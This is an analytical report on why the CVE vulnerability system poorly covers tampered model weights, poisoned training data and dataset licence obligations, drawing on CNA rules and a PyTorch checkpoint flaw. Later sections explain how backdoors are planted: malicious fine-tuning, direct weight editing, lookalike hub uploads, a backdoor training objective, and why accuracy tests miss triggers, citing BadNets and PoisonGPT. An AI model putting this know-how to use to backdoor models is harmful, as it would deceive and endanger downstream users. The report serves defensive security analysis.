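# Cataloguing risks in AI components that CVE does not cover: tampered weights, poisoned datasets and dataset licences

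## Background: vulnerability lists and the parts of an AI system

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list of security flaws in software and hardware. It dates from 1999. The MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit, maintains it with sponsorship from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Every flaw on the list has an identifier made of the letters CVE, a year and a number, so that vendors and users can be sure they mean the same flaw. *CVEs and the NVD Process*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes CVE as a dictionary of vulnerabilities in "specific code bases, such as software applications or open libraries".

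AI systems contain a good deal of ordinary software, which CVE covers reasonably well. They also contain parts that are not ordinary software, namely the model's weights (numbers learned from data), the data itself, and the licence terms that came with the data. CVE is a poor fit for three risks in these parts. Someone may alter the weights before release, someone may plant harmful material where data collectors will pick it up, and the data may carry licence conditions that no downstream user has noticed.

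### From a report to a patch

PyTorch is an open-source Python package that many developers use to build and run AI models. It saves a model to a "checkpoint" file using pickle, Python's format for storing objects. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object, and an attacker can write instructions that run a program of their choice when the file is loaded. PyTorch therefore offers a restricted loading mode, `weights_only=True`, which accepts far fewer kinds of instruction.

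Ji'an Zhou, a security researcher, found a vulnerability in the restricted mode. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), an entry in an open database of flaws in open-source packages, describes two mistakes in the loader. The loader let an instruction for filling in a dictionary act on objects that were not dictionaries, which corrupts memory, and it did not check that a file held as much data as it declared. An attacker who persuaded someone to load a crafted checkpoint might be able to run code on that person's machine.

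GitHub, which hosts PyTorch's code, is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to assign CVE identifiers within a stated scope. It reserved the identifier CVE-2026-24747 for the flaw on 26 January 2026 and published the record the next day. That record, the CVE Program's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), lists every PyTorch version before 2.10.0 as affected and 2.10.0 as the fix. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require a record to include an affected product and the type or cause of the flaw.

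CNAs normally take the vulnerability type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a separate catalogue of kinds of flaw. A CVE record describes a particular instance of a flaw that a CWE entry defines in general terms. The PyTorch record lists CWE-502 (rebuilding objects from untrusted data) and CWE-94 (code injection). The same two entries could apply to thousands of unrelated products.

Severity scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which converts a set of yes-or-no and low-or-high judgements into a number up to 10. GitHub scored this flaw 8.8, "high". An attacker can exploit it over a network, with little difficulty and no account on the target machine, and could cause a serious loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability (secrets leak, data changes, the system stops). The score would be 9.8 if the attack did not require a user to load the file. A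 CVSS base score measures how bad an attack would be, not whether anyone is attacking. In a note dated 30 January in the same record, CISA listed known exploitation as "none".

The record reached the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, about an hour after publication. NVD copies the CVE list, and its staff then add information, a step NIST calls enrichment. They read and tag the references, assign a CWE type, supply a CVSS score if one is missing, and attach standard product names from the Common Platform Enumeration scheme. The product names matter most for automation because NIST intends them for tools that check an organisation's systems against the database.

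NIST (2026) reported that CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that its staff enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still had a backlog. Since 15 April 2026 it has given priority to flaws that attackers are known to exploit and to flaws in software that the US federal government uses or that meets an official definition of "critical". Other flaws still appear in the database, but with the lowest priority and no date for enrichment. Any proposal to handle models and datasets through the same process has to account for this backlog.

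The last step happens inside the organisation that uses the software. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is an inventory of a program's components, including the components of those components. The US National Security Agency compares it to a list of ingredients (NSA, 2026). CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which agencies from several countries co-wrote, sets out the minimum an SBOM should contain and tells organisations to use tools that generate and analyse SBOMs. One such tool is a scanner, which searches the vulnerability databases for each component name and version in the SBOM and reports any matches.

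The scanner works from entries like OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), which covers an earlier flaw in the same restricted loading mode, also found by Zhou. The entry contains a machine-readable package identifier, `pkg:pypi/torch`, and lists 38 affected versions up to 2.5.1, with 2.6.0 as the fixed version. A program can compare these details with an inventory in a fraction of a second, without human judgement. Organisations can also use version numbers to make their own assessments. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747*, a page from the Linux distribution's security tracker, lists the PyTorch 2.6.0 in its "trixie" release as vulnerable because that version includes the 2025 fix but predates the 2026 one.

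Even here, one wrong field can stop a scanner from finding a flaw, though databases agree on its CVE number and description. After a revision in February, OSV's entry for the 2026 flaw gave the package name as `pytorch` and listed two affected versions, 0.1.2 and 1.0.2. Python users install PyTorch under the name `torch`, so a scanner that relied on that entry alone would miss almost everyone with the problem. Makers of products that contain PyTorch also have to work out which of their own packages include the bad version. By July 2026 the software company Red Hat had added such a breakdown for its OpenShift AI platform to the CVE record, listing an update for one component and marking several others "unaffected".

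Users can fix the vulnerability by installing PyTorch 2.10.0 or later. PyTorch's maintainers were able to release a corrected version because they could find the faulty checks in the source code and rewrite them. Problems with weights, datasets and licences cannot be fixed in the same way.

### How a model comes about

Most widely used AI models are neural networks, which are large formulas with adjustable numbers. Making one starts with a dataset, a collection of examples of text, images, sound or program code. The developer, or more often someone else, gathers the examples, frequently by running software that copies pages from the web (scraping). A dataset may come as a set of files or as a list of web addresses from which each user downloads the items separately.

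Training comes next. The developer starts with numbers that are close to random, feeds in batches of examples, measures how far the network's output is from the desired output, and shifts every number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If $\theta$ stands for all the numbers together, $L(\theta)$ for the error on the current batch and $\eta$ for a small step size, one step in its simplest form is

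$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

where $\nabla L(\theta)$ gives, for each number, how steeply the error rises as that number rises. Training repeats the step many thousands of times or more. The numbers at the end are the model's weights, and they determine its behaviour. A weights file stores them, usually with labels for which part of the network each block of numbers belongs to. Seven billion weights at two bytes each make a file of 14 gigabytes.

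Few organisations train a model from scratch, because fine-tuning an existing one is much cheaper. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished "base" model on a smaller, more specialised dataset, such as a company's past exchanges with customers. It uses the same kind of step as the original training and starts from the existing weights, so the new model inherits most of what the base model learned, whether or not the organisation wants it.

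Developers who share their models usually upload the weights to a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face where anyone can publish, describe and download models and datasets. In the final stage, deployment, an organisation loads the weights into software such as PyTorch, connects that software to an application, and lets people or other programs use it. The system then has at least three kinds of AI component, meaning parts that developers obtain or ship as a unit: the weights, the data they were trained on, and the code that loads them, which is the only one of the three that resembles what CVE was built for.

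Code and weights differ partly in how easily people can read them. A reviewer who suspects a flaw in PyTorch's loader can read the source and point to the missing check. A weights file contains billions of decimal numbers, and no single number means "refuse this request" or "approve that invoice". Behaviour arises from many of them acting together, and training set each one in response to a large share of the data. Researchers can sometimes trace a behaviour to part of a network, but the work is slow and the results are partial.

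People can read any item in a dataset, since the items are ordinary sentences and pictures, but they cannot read all of them. The data also contains no instructions, so a reviewer cannot look for a faulty one as they would in code. An item that looks harmless on its own may do damage only after training, in combination with others.

A dataset licence is a plain-text document, usually short, in which the copyright holder permits use of the data under certain conditions. These conditions, called licence obligations, may include crediting the source, not using the material commercially, and sharing anything built from it under the same terms. Even a clear and lawful licence can cause trouble, because the problem is how someone uses the data. Changing the text of the licence would not help, and users have no right to change it.

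### Who changes what

In *weight tampering*, an attacker changes a model's weights before other people receive them, either by further training or by editing the numbers directly. The attacker needs a copy of the weights and a way to get the altered version to users. In *data poisoning at source*, an attacker changes data that somebody else will later collect and train on. This attacker never touches the model and may not know who will build it. A *licence obligation* is a condition attached to the data from the start. It involves no attacker and no alteration, and the model works as its developer intended.

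Both attacks can produce a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. For example, an image classifier might label street signs correctly unless they have a certain sticker on them. The resulting backdoors can look identical, but the two attacks differ in how they can be detected and repaired. If someone tampered with a weights file after its developer finished it, comparing the file with the developer's original will reveal a difference, and the original is a clean replacement. If the training data was poisoned, the file on the hub is exactly the one the developer made, so the comparison will show no difference and there is no clean version to restore. Other developers who trained on the same data may also have the same backdoor.

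The PyTorch flaw is easy to confuse with weight tampering because both involve a malicious weights file. An attack using the PyTorch flaw relies on a malformed file to exploit a mistake in the loader, and it fails once that mistake is corrected. A file with tampered weights can be well-formed, in which case PyTorch 2.10.0 loads it normally and the harm begins when the model starts producing outputs.

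NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and publishes AI software and models, has argued that this division should determine where CVE identifiers go. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* sorts the CVEs proposed for models into flaws in the surrounding software, supply-chain problems, and statistical tendencies that all models share, such as memorising some of their training data. NVIDIA would give CVE identifiers to flaws in the surrounding software. It counts tampered weights and poisoned datasets as supply-chain problems and prefers to leave them to other mechanisms, though it concedes that a deliberately poisoned model with a reproducible backdoor may deserve a CVE. NVIDIA has an interest in where the blame for a bad model falls, and the post gives no count of cases. The sorting is still useful, but it has no category for licence obligations.

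### An invented case

This report will refer again to the following invented example. A research group scrapes text from the web and publishes it as dataset D. A laboratory trains a base model, B, on D and uploads the weights to a model hub. A company downloads B, fine-tunes it on its own customer correspondence, and deploys the result, model C, to answer questions from the public.

Each risk can reach the company in a different way. An attacker might upload an altered copy of B under a name that looks like the laboratory's, and the company might download it. Another attacker might edit some web pages shortly before the research group scrapes them, which would affect D, B and perhaps C, even though the group and the laboratory acted honestly. Or the licence for some of the text in D might forbid commercial use, while the company runs C for profit.

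Suppose the company also has an old version of PyTorch. Its SBOM lists `torch` with a version number below 2.10.0, a scanner with correct data finds CVE-2026-24747, and an engineer installs the update. But the scanner has no data on B or D. If the company's inventory covers only software packages, it lists neither of them. The Australian edition of the international SBOM guidance, from the national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC, 2026), notes that AI systems may need elements beyond the minimum. AI bills of materials are meant to supply these by listing models and datasets alongside code. Even if the company listed B and D, the scanner would need a record to match them to. That record would have to identify the altered file, the poisoned pages or the licence condition, and give the engineer some equivalent of "install 2.10.0".

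## How CVE decides what counts, and where AI components fail the test

CVE could in principle hold a record for the altered copy of B or the poisoned text in D, but whether it does depends on the operational rules for CNAs. The CVE Board approves these rules, and the current version, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026. Each CNA applies the rules itself within an approved scope, and many CNAs are companies deciding about their own products. There are more than 530 CNAs, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026).

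The CVE Program uses "must" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for options. Most of its rules on what counts as a vulnerability are recommendations or options, so two CNAs can reach different decisions about the same backdoored model without either breaking a rule.

### The tests, one at a time

The first half of the official definition describes a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit, with harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second half is looser and covers "a set of conditions or behaviors" that lets someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The rules do not explain how the halves fit together. A CNA that follows the first half will want to see a faulty part, while one that follows the second could accept bad behaviour even if nobody can identify the part responsible, which is the usual situation with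 a neural network.

CVE-2025-32434, a 2025 flaw in PyTorch's restricted loading mode that version 2.6.0 fixed, satisfies both halves of the test. PyTorch is plainly a product. The restricted mode exists to stop a weights file from running its own code, and a crafted file could bypass it.

Suppose an attacker breaks into the laboratory's account on the model hub and replaces B with a version that has a backdoor. The rules don't limit products to code, and rule 4.1.8 fits this case closely. Under that rule, CNAs may treat it as a vulnerability when someone has modified a product to make it malicious. The examples include trojan horses, backdoors and "similar supply chain compromises".

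The company in the invented case is in a more awkward position, because its attacker uploaded the altered copy under a name that resembled the laboratory's. The real B is untouched, so a record that listed it as affected would be wrong. The fake is arguably malicious in itself, and under rule 4.1.7 CNAs must not treat "general purpose deliberately malicious code" as a vulnerability. The CNA would have to decide whether weights are code and whether a fake chatbot model is "general purpose", and a careful one could probably decide either way.

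Poisoning fits less well. The web pages that the attacker edited are not a product in any ordinary sense. D may be one, but it faithfully copies what was on the web that day, as intended. B is certainly a product and contains the backdoor, but nobody modified B to add it; the backdoor was there from the first version. A CNA that wanted to include B would have to stretch "similar supply chain compromises" or rely on the looser half of the definition.

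A licence obligation is no weakness at all. D works as its publisher meant it to, and so does every model trained on it.

Even if a CNA accepts that a weakness exists, it should assign an identifier only if the weakness has a security impact, such as more access for an attacker or less availability for everyone else. A backdoor that makes C reveal one customer's letters to another has such an impact. If the backdoor only makes C recommend a certain brand of printer, the CNA may fairly ask what security policy that violates. The harm from poisoning depends on whether the planted text survived collection and filtering and then took effect in training. CNAs need "reasonable evidence" of a vulnerability, so somebody will usually have to show the bad behaviour in a finished model. Breaking a licence may expose the company to a lawsuit, but it doesn't leak secrets, change data or stop anything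 from working.

The rules also use the phrase "independently fixable", which CNAs apply when counting vulnerabilities, not when deciding whether a flaw qualifies. Two problems that engineers could fix separately should have separate identifiers. CNAs should assign identifiers "whether or not a Fix is available", so a backdoor is not excluded just because no one knows how to remove it.

The counting rules are hard to apply to models, though. Suppose five laboratories trained models on D. If the research group cleans D, the next laboratory to use it is safe, but the owners of the five existing models each have to retrain. The dataset and the five models therefore seem to be six separate problems. But CNAs must not issue more than one identifier to products that are vulnerable because they share the same code, and it is unclear whether five models trained on the same text "share code". When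 in doubt, a CNA should by default issue one identifier if it is unsure whether two issues are separately fixable, but several if it is unsure whether two products share vulnerable code. With models trained on common data, it may well be unsure about both, and the defaults then conflict.

A record must also name at least one affected product, using details such as the supplier, product name, versions and dates. CVE-2025-32434 meets this requirement easily because it affects PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1. For the hijacked copy of B, the hub, the account, the model's name and the dates on which the bad file was available would identify it well enough.

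Poisoning has the most trouble with this test. A record could list D with its date of collection. It could also list B as "unknown", a status the rules provide for products that may be affected, which can be permanent if somebody suspects the product but nobody has investigated. But the CNA would first have to know that the laboratory trained on D. And if the same poisoned pages ended up in six other datasets, the CNA would want to name a website on a certain date. The licence obligation passes this test easily, since D has a publisher, a name and a date, but it has already failed the others.

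| Test | Weight tampering | Data poisoning at source | Licence obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness in a product | Passes at the CNA's discretion if someone altered a real product; doubtful for a lookalike | Doubtful: nobody modified the model | Fails |
| Exploitable, with harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability | Passes if the hidden behaviour has a security impact | Passes only once someone shows the behaviour in a trained model | Fails |
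| Independently fixable (a counting rule) | One problem: replace the file | Unclear: the dataset and each model need separate repairs | Nothing to fix |
| Identifiable product and version or date | Passes | Often fails: the affected models may be unknown | Passes |

The other required fields are less of an obstacle. A record must have a description in English. Since version 4.2.0, CNAs may temporarily leave the type of flaw open if they cannot yet determine it. A record must also cite at least one public reference other than itself, so somebody has to publish an account of the backdoor before the CVE record appears or at the same time.

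CNAs should also list fixed versions. For tampered weights, the clean copy of B is the original, so the "fixed" version is older than the affected one. Software tools are generally built for fixes that come later, and a scanner that treats everything older than the fix as vulnerable would flag the wrong file.

### A file that the loader reads correctly

A checkpoint that exploits CVE-2025-32434 no longer works as an attack once an engineer updates PyTorch from 2.5.1 to 2.6.0. A single identifier is useful here because every PyTorch user had the same vulnerability and fixes it with the same update.

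Updating PyTorch does not fix the hijacked copy of B, because the file is well-formed. Version 2.5.1, version 2.10.0 and any competing software that can read the file will all load the same backdoored model. A CVE record against PyTorch for this backdoor would be false, because there is no affected version to list. Any identifier would have to be assigned to the weights.

### No formal ban

CVE's rules do not exclude AI models, although people sometimes speak as though they did. Under rule 4.2.3, CNAs must not use the type of technology as the sole basis for a decision, and the rule includes artificial intelligence and machine learning among its examples. The fact that something is a model is therefore not a sufficient reason for refusal. The rule has kept the same number and wording since version 4.0, which the CVE Program put into effect in August 2024.

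The instruction for hard cases has not changed either. A CNA that has made a reasonable effort and still cannot decide should assign an identifier, so that people can discuss the "vulnerability-like" issue by name. If a consensus then forms, the programme must consider whether to update its guidance. Another rule lets CNAs recognise new types of vulnerability as circumstances change, as happened when faster computers made old encryption methods breakable.

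Two rules do exclude some cases. One is that CNAs must not assign identifiers to flaws planted on purpose for education or research. The standard example is WebGoat, a deliberately insecure web application for teaching. The rule would presumably also cover a backdoored model that a researcher uploads to a hub to prove that the attack works, even if other people later download the model for real use. Public demonstrations of backdoors therefore do not appear on the CVE list, so the lack of entries is not evidence that nobody has built one.

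Under the other restriction, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or someone implemented it wrongly. A tool that scans weights for backdoors and misses one would normally get no CVE for the miss.

Everything else is discretionary, and the CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier, decides first. If a supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree. If the issue is already public and the supplier refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the question goes to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. If the Root decides that there is a vulnerability, it must direct another CNA to assign an identifier. This may be a "CNA of last resort", which takes cases that no other CNA covers. If the report is unpublished and the supplier decides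 that there is no vulnerability, the reporter has to start a formal dispute.

OpenAI's policy (2025) is an example of how a model developer may use this position. OpenAI is a CNA for its own products. The policy excludes what OpenAI calls "AI model safety vulnerabilities", meaning problems of behaviour or content such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and hallucinations, and directs reports of them to other channels. OpenAI will generally assign identifiers for flaws in software it distributes, but generally not for flaws on its own servers.

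The policy does not mention backdoors. A backdoor is a problem of behaviour, but one that leaked user data would also compromise confidentiality, which the policy does cover. This may not matter for a model that people can reach only through OpenAI's servers, because the server-side exclusion would probably apply anyway. Microsoft and Google treat hosted products differently, and by December 2024 both had begun to publish CVEs for cloud flaws that require no action from users, according to the CVE Board's minutes (CVE Board, 2024).

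### NVIDIA's case against CVEs for models

NVIDIA sorts proposed model CVEs into software flaws, supply-chain problems and statistical tendencies. It bases this on a more general argument that a model is a static file of parameters loaded by other software, and that the weaknesses an attacker can exploit are in that software, for example in how it manages sessions or controls access.

NVIDIA draws a comparison with SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the application passes them to the database. The database works as designed. The application is at fault for failing to clean the input, and nobody would issue a CVE against the database.

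NVIDIA asks two questions about each case. Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property? And is the issue specific to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it? For most attacks on models, the answer to both is no. An attacker can copy a model's behaviour by sending it enough queries, work out whether a certain record was in its training data, or alter an image slightly so that the model classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Any model with unrestricted access is vulnerable to such attacks to some degree, so a CVE for one of them would give users nothing to act on.

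This part of the argument is sound. Under the CVE rules, a record should contain enough information to distinguish a vulnerability from similar ones, and "this model sometimes memorises its training data" is not specific enough to do that.

The argument is much weaker for a backdoor. A model that responds to a secret trigger has failed at its intended function, and the trigger works only on that model and its descendants, so the answer to both of NVIDIA's questions is yes. The SQL comparison also fits poorly, because application developers know what injected commands look like and can filter them out, but they cannot filter for a trigger that only the attacker knows. A closer comparison would be a copy of the database program altered to accept a secret password, and Rule 4.1.8 would let a CNA list such a copy.

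NVIDIA concedes some of this by making an exception for deliberately poisoned models, on the grounds that the poisoned weights are "a discrete, trackable artifact". As worded, the exception covers backdoors that enter through training data. It is less clear whether it covers a model whose finished weights an attacker edits directly, since NVIDIA lists "tampered weights" among the supply-chain problems. But the reason for the exception applies equally there, because in both cases there is one bad file that people need to be able to identify.

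NVIDIA also argues that when a model file runs malicious code during loading, the loading software is at fault, because converting the file to a safe format or switching to other software removes the risk. By the same reasoning, the fault in a model with tampered weights is in the weights, because conversion copies the numbers that encode the backdoor.

NVIDIA is also stricter than the rules in three ways. Its summary of CVE policy omits the looser half of the definition, which covers conditions and behaviours. It says CVEs track "discrete, fixable weaknesses", although CNAs should assign identifiers even without a fix. And it would have supply-chain problems handled outside CVE, but rule 4.1.8 lists supply-chain compromises among the things a CNA may include. NVIDIA is best read as recommending how CNAs should use their discretion, since the rules do not require its narrower approach.

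### What an identifier is for

Much of the disagreement is about what a CVE number is for. NVIDIA sees it as the start of a repair, in which a security team sees the number, judges how urgent the problem is and installs a fix. On this view, a record with nothing to install is just a distraction.

Others value having a shared name for each problem. Yonatan Keller, a product manager at the security company Zafran, writes in *No CVE, no problem?* that findings about AI systems are currently scattered across blogs, code repositories and separate advisories. If every researcher describes a data-poisoning technique differently, defenders cannot easily tell whether two reports concern the same thing, and scanners have nothing definite to search for. Keller reports that cases of model poisoning typically get no CVE because they concern a system's behaviour rather than a discrete defect that someone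 can patch.

Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* goes further and calls for new AI vulnerability standards within trusted frameworks like the CVE Program. Both companies sell security products and would gain from a larger market for AI findings.

Some specialists in ordinary software flaws also see CVE primarily as a naming system. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Jerry Gamblin of the firm Empirical Security argued that the programme exists to solve a naming problem. Ray Carney of the security company Tenable said that a CVE record establishes that a vulnerability exists but not whether an organisation should deal with it first. Neither was talking about AI models, but if they are right, the lack of a patch is a poor reason for CVE not to assign a name.

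The dispute matters less for tampered weights, because users can usually do something about them. Anyone who downloaded the hijacked copy of B can delete it and fetch the original, so a record would serve both NVIDIA's purpose and Keller's. For poisoning, a record would serve one purpose better than the other. A shared name would help researchers refer to the same incident, but it would do much less for the company's engineer, who cannot tell from the name whether the planted text ever got into B.

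### The CVE AI Working Group

According to Keller, AI and vulnerability specialists formed a CVE AI Working Group in August 2024 to work out which problems in AI systems should get CVE identifiers. By December the group had 30 members and had written a survey on what is "CVE-able". One CVE Board member pressed for guidelines soon, arguing that outside organisations might otherwise shape CVE's scope in AI, and do so inconsistently.

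On 8 January 2025 the CVE Board (2025) heard that the group was drafting a document to clarify when CNAs should assign identifiers for AI-related vulnerabilities. The members agreed to a blog post to involve the wider community early, so that formal guidance would not surprise anyone.

In the survey, members of the group described specific cases in which they would assign a CVE, and the results were "surprisingly mixed", according to the CVE Board's minutes of 22 January 2025. If people who had volunteered to consider the question disagreed over specific cases, CNAs with less interest in AI are unlikely to agree more without guidance. The group was also still working on its vocabulary, including the distinctions between a model, a system, an architecture and parameters. These distinctions matter because a CVE record has to name a product, and "the model" could refer to a weights file, a hosted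 service or a whole family of releases.

The blog post went live on 18 February 2025, according to the CVE Board's minutes of the following day. A sister group for CWE had commented on it and was drafting new weakness types for AI, which CVE records could then cite. Keller describes an early conclusion of the CVE group about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. The attack generally should not get a CVE if it merely slips past a filter, but it can get one if it results in a recognised kind of security weakness, such as exposure of personal data or hidden functionality. Nobody seems to have applied this distinction to backdoors, but a backdoor is a very clear case of hidden functionality.

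By the autumn the group had a draft "playbook" for organisations that release products with AI in them. According to the CVE Board's minutes of 1 October 2025, it covered issues such as prompt injection and "model deserialization bugs", the type of loading flaw that includes CVE-2025-32434. The group stressed that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's view. At least as the Board discussed it, the draft concentrated on the problems that CVE already covers best. Tampered weights, poisoned data and licences do not appear in the minutes.

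The Board had not yet decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and the minutes give no publication date. It is unclear whether CNAs ever received a final version. Its guidance has not been added to the operational rules. The revision history of version 4.2.0, approved more than ten months after that meeting, lists changes on default settings, detection bypass, disputes and other topics, but none specifically on AI.

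Most of the programme's recent attention to AI has gone to a different subject, the use of AI to find flaws in ordinary software. This was the theme of the July 2026 forum and the reason for the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a six-month trial in which leading AI companies can assign identifiers for vulnerabilities they discover. The pilot supplements the ordinary rules. Under one of its conditions, participants should not assign an identifier if the vulnerable set-up lacks "meaningful real-world security relevance". This is stricter than the general advice to assign when in doubt, but understandable given how many findings the programme expects.

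### How many AI flaws are on the list

One way to investigate CVE's coverage of AI is to count the relevant entries. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) analysed AI-related entries on the CVE list from 2021 to 2025. There were too many records to read by hand, so the study used several AI agents in an "actor-critic" arrangement, in which one agent proposes an answer and another checks it. The system placed each CVE in one of three categories: Non-AI, AI Supply Chain or Adversarial AI.

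The design makes it possible to study the whole list, but AI-related flaws are rare among CVEs, so even a small error rate can greatly distort a count of them. If 1,000 records in a list of 100,000 concerned AI, a classifier that found all 1,000 and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would report 1,990 AI-related records. Almost half of those would be mistakes.

Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University told the July 2026 forum that language models were better at recognising vulnerable code than at choosing its CWE type, and often picked the right family but the wrong member. He did not regard them as authoritative classifiers. His tests used labels from NVD data, which he acknowledged may contain errors. Maugeri's three categories are far broader than CWE's, so sorting into them should be easier, but a second agent that checks the first may miss the same errors.

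The category names can also mislead. A flaw in PyTorch's loader, which NVIDIA would classify as software, could plausibly count as AI Supply Chain in Maugeri's scheme because AI developers depend on PyTorch. A high count in that category would then be evidence that CVE covers AI software well, but not much evidence about weights. More basically, a study of the CVE list can count only what CNAs have accepted, so it would miss a backdoored model that a CNA rejected or that nobody thought to report.

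### After the identifier

If a CNA does issue a CVE for the hijacked copy of B, the record joins a system under heavy strain. Cybersecurity Dive reports that GitHub alone has published more than 7,000 identifiers so far in 2026, which one of its staff believed to be an annual record for any CNA. Some participants in the July forum said they now receive at least ten times as many reports as before, including many duplicates and false alarms.

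Reports about AI components would probably go to the parts of the CVE system that are already most strained. A research group that publishes a dataset is unlikely to be a CNA, so a report about D might well end up with a CNA of last resort. Daniel Larson of CISA told the forum that these CNAs already struggle with projects that have no obvious owner and depend on overloaded suppliers to confirm what is wrong. Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat described how inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a known flaw to the products that contain it. She was speaking of software, which at least has package names and version numbers.

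NIST decided in April 2026 to enrich fewer NVD records, which adds to the difficulty. Unless a record for B met one of NIST's priority criteria, it would wait without a standard product name, and the company's scanner would have only what the CNA had entered in the product field.

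## Tampering with model weights

If the laboratory's base model B is open-weight, meaning that the developer lets anyone download it, an attacker can easily get a copy from the hub, change it and pass the result on.

### How attackers alter a model

Most public demonstrations use malicious fine-tuning. Using the same tools as honest developers, the attacker continues to train the finished model on a mixture of ordinary examples, which keep it good at its normal work, and examples of the unwanted behaviour. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes a coding model that behaves as if it had a secret extra instruction in every conversation. The training took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). The same method could make a fraud filter approve every email from one chosen sender.

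Direct editing changes a model's weights by calculation instead of training. Some parts of a language model work a little like a lookup table, supplying what the model has learned to associate with a subject when the text mentions it. Researchers have developed ways to find and overwrite a single association, partly so that developers could correct an outdated fact without retraining. An attacker can use the same methods to insert a false association, and the edit changes only a small part of the file. Editing attacks that worked on older models tend to have less effect on recent ones, so direct editing may matter less than it did.

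An attacker can also swap the file after the developer has finished with it, by taking over the developer's hub account, breaking into a company's internal store of models or interfering with a download. Uploading a lookalike under a similar name has much the same effect and doesn't require a break-in. The attacker still has to make the altered weights, usually by fine-tuning or editing a model. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* identifies model conversion as another opportunity for tampering. Many people download a compressed copy that runs on cheaper hardware instead of the developer's original file, and often the copy was made by a volunteer they know nothing about.

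Malicious code in a model file is a software problem, like the PyTorch loading flaws. Trend Micro cites a study by the software company JFrog that found such code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, but this count is not evidence of altered weights.

### The backdoor objective

Let $f_\theta$ be the original model with weights $\theta$, and $f_{\theta'}$ the altered model with weights $\theta'$. Let $\tau(x)$ stand for an input $x$ with the trigger added, and $a(x)$ for the output that the attacker wants in that case. The attacker is looking for weights $\theta'$ such that

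$$f_{\theta'}(x) = f_\theta(x) \quad \text{for ordinary inputs } x,$$

$$f_{\theta'}(\tau(x)) = a(x) \quad \text{for triggered inputs.}$$

Fine-tuning only approximates this. If $\ell$ measures how far one output is from another, the attacker tries to make the following sum small, averaged over many inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(f_{\theta'}(x),\, f_\theta(x))\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(f_{\theta'}(\tau(x)),\, a(x))\big]$$

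The first term penalises any visible change in ordinary behaviour, and the second penalises a trigger that fails to work. The attacker uses $\lambda$ to set how much the second term counts relative to the first. A large network has so many weights that the attacker can usually make both terms small.

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions attacks in which the trigger is several short strings scattered over a conversation rather than a fixed phrase, and others in which fine-tuning the model activates the hidden behaviour. A backdoor activated by fine-tuning would be especially bad for the company in the invented case, because it might test B, find nothing wrong, and then activate the backdoor itself by training C.

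A small example shows why an accuracy test misses this tampering. Suppose the original B answers 9,200 of 10,000 test questions correctly (92%) and the altered copy answers 9,195 (91.95%). With a fresh set of 10,000 questions, chance alone would typically move either score by about 0.27 percentage points ($\sqrt{0.92 \times 0.08 / 10{,}000} \approx 0.0027$), more than five times the difference between the two models. If the tester then adds the trigger to 100 questions and the altered copy gives the attacker's answer every time, the attack success rate is 100%. The accuracy test did not detect this because none of its questions contained the trigger.

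*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports the same pattern in real but small language models. The backdoored models stayed at about 88% accuracy on clean questions, while the attack succeeded on nearly all triggered questions.

A longer test of the same kind hardly helps. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical vocabulary has around 50,000 of them. A trigger of two tokens in a row has 2.5 billion possibilities, and a tester trying 100 a second would need about 289 days to get through them. Three tokens would take nearly 40,000 years. The tester would also have to recognise the attacker's output as wrong, which is harder for subtly insecure code than for a misread street sign.

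### Demonstrations from 2017 to 2026

*You Are the Trigger* credits the first hidden trojan in a neural network to Geigel in 2013. The better-known starting point is *BadNets*, which Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg of New York University published in 2017. They considered a customer who pays somebody else to train a model or downloads a finished one. In one experiment, they trained a detector for American street signs on normal images mixed with deliberately mislabelled images of signs with a small added sticker. The model did about as well on clean images as one trained only on correctly labelled images, but it misclassified more than 90% of the stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. The backdoor also partly survived when they retrained the network for another task.

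PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration by the French company Mithril Security, edited a model's weights directly. The company changed one fact in GPT-J, an open language model with six billion weights, so that it gave the wrong name for the first person on the moon. It then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under a slightly misspelled version of the developer's name. On a standard benchmark, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points.

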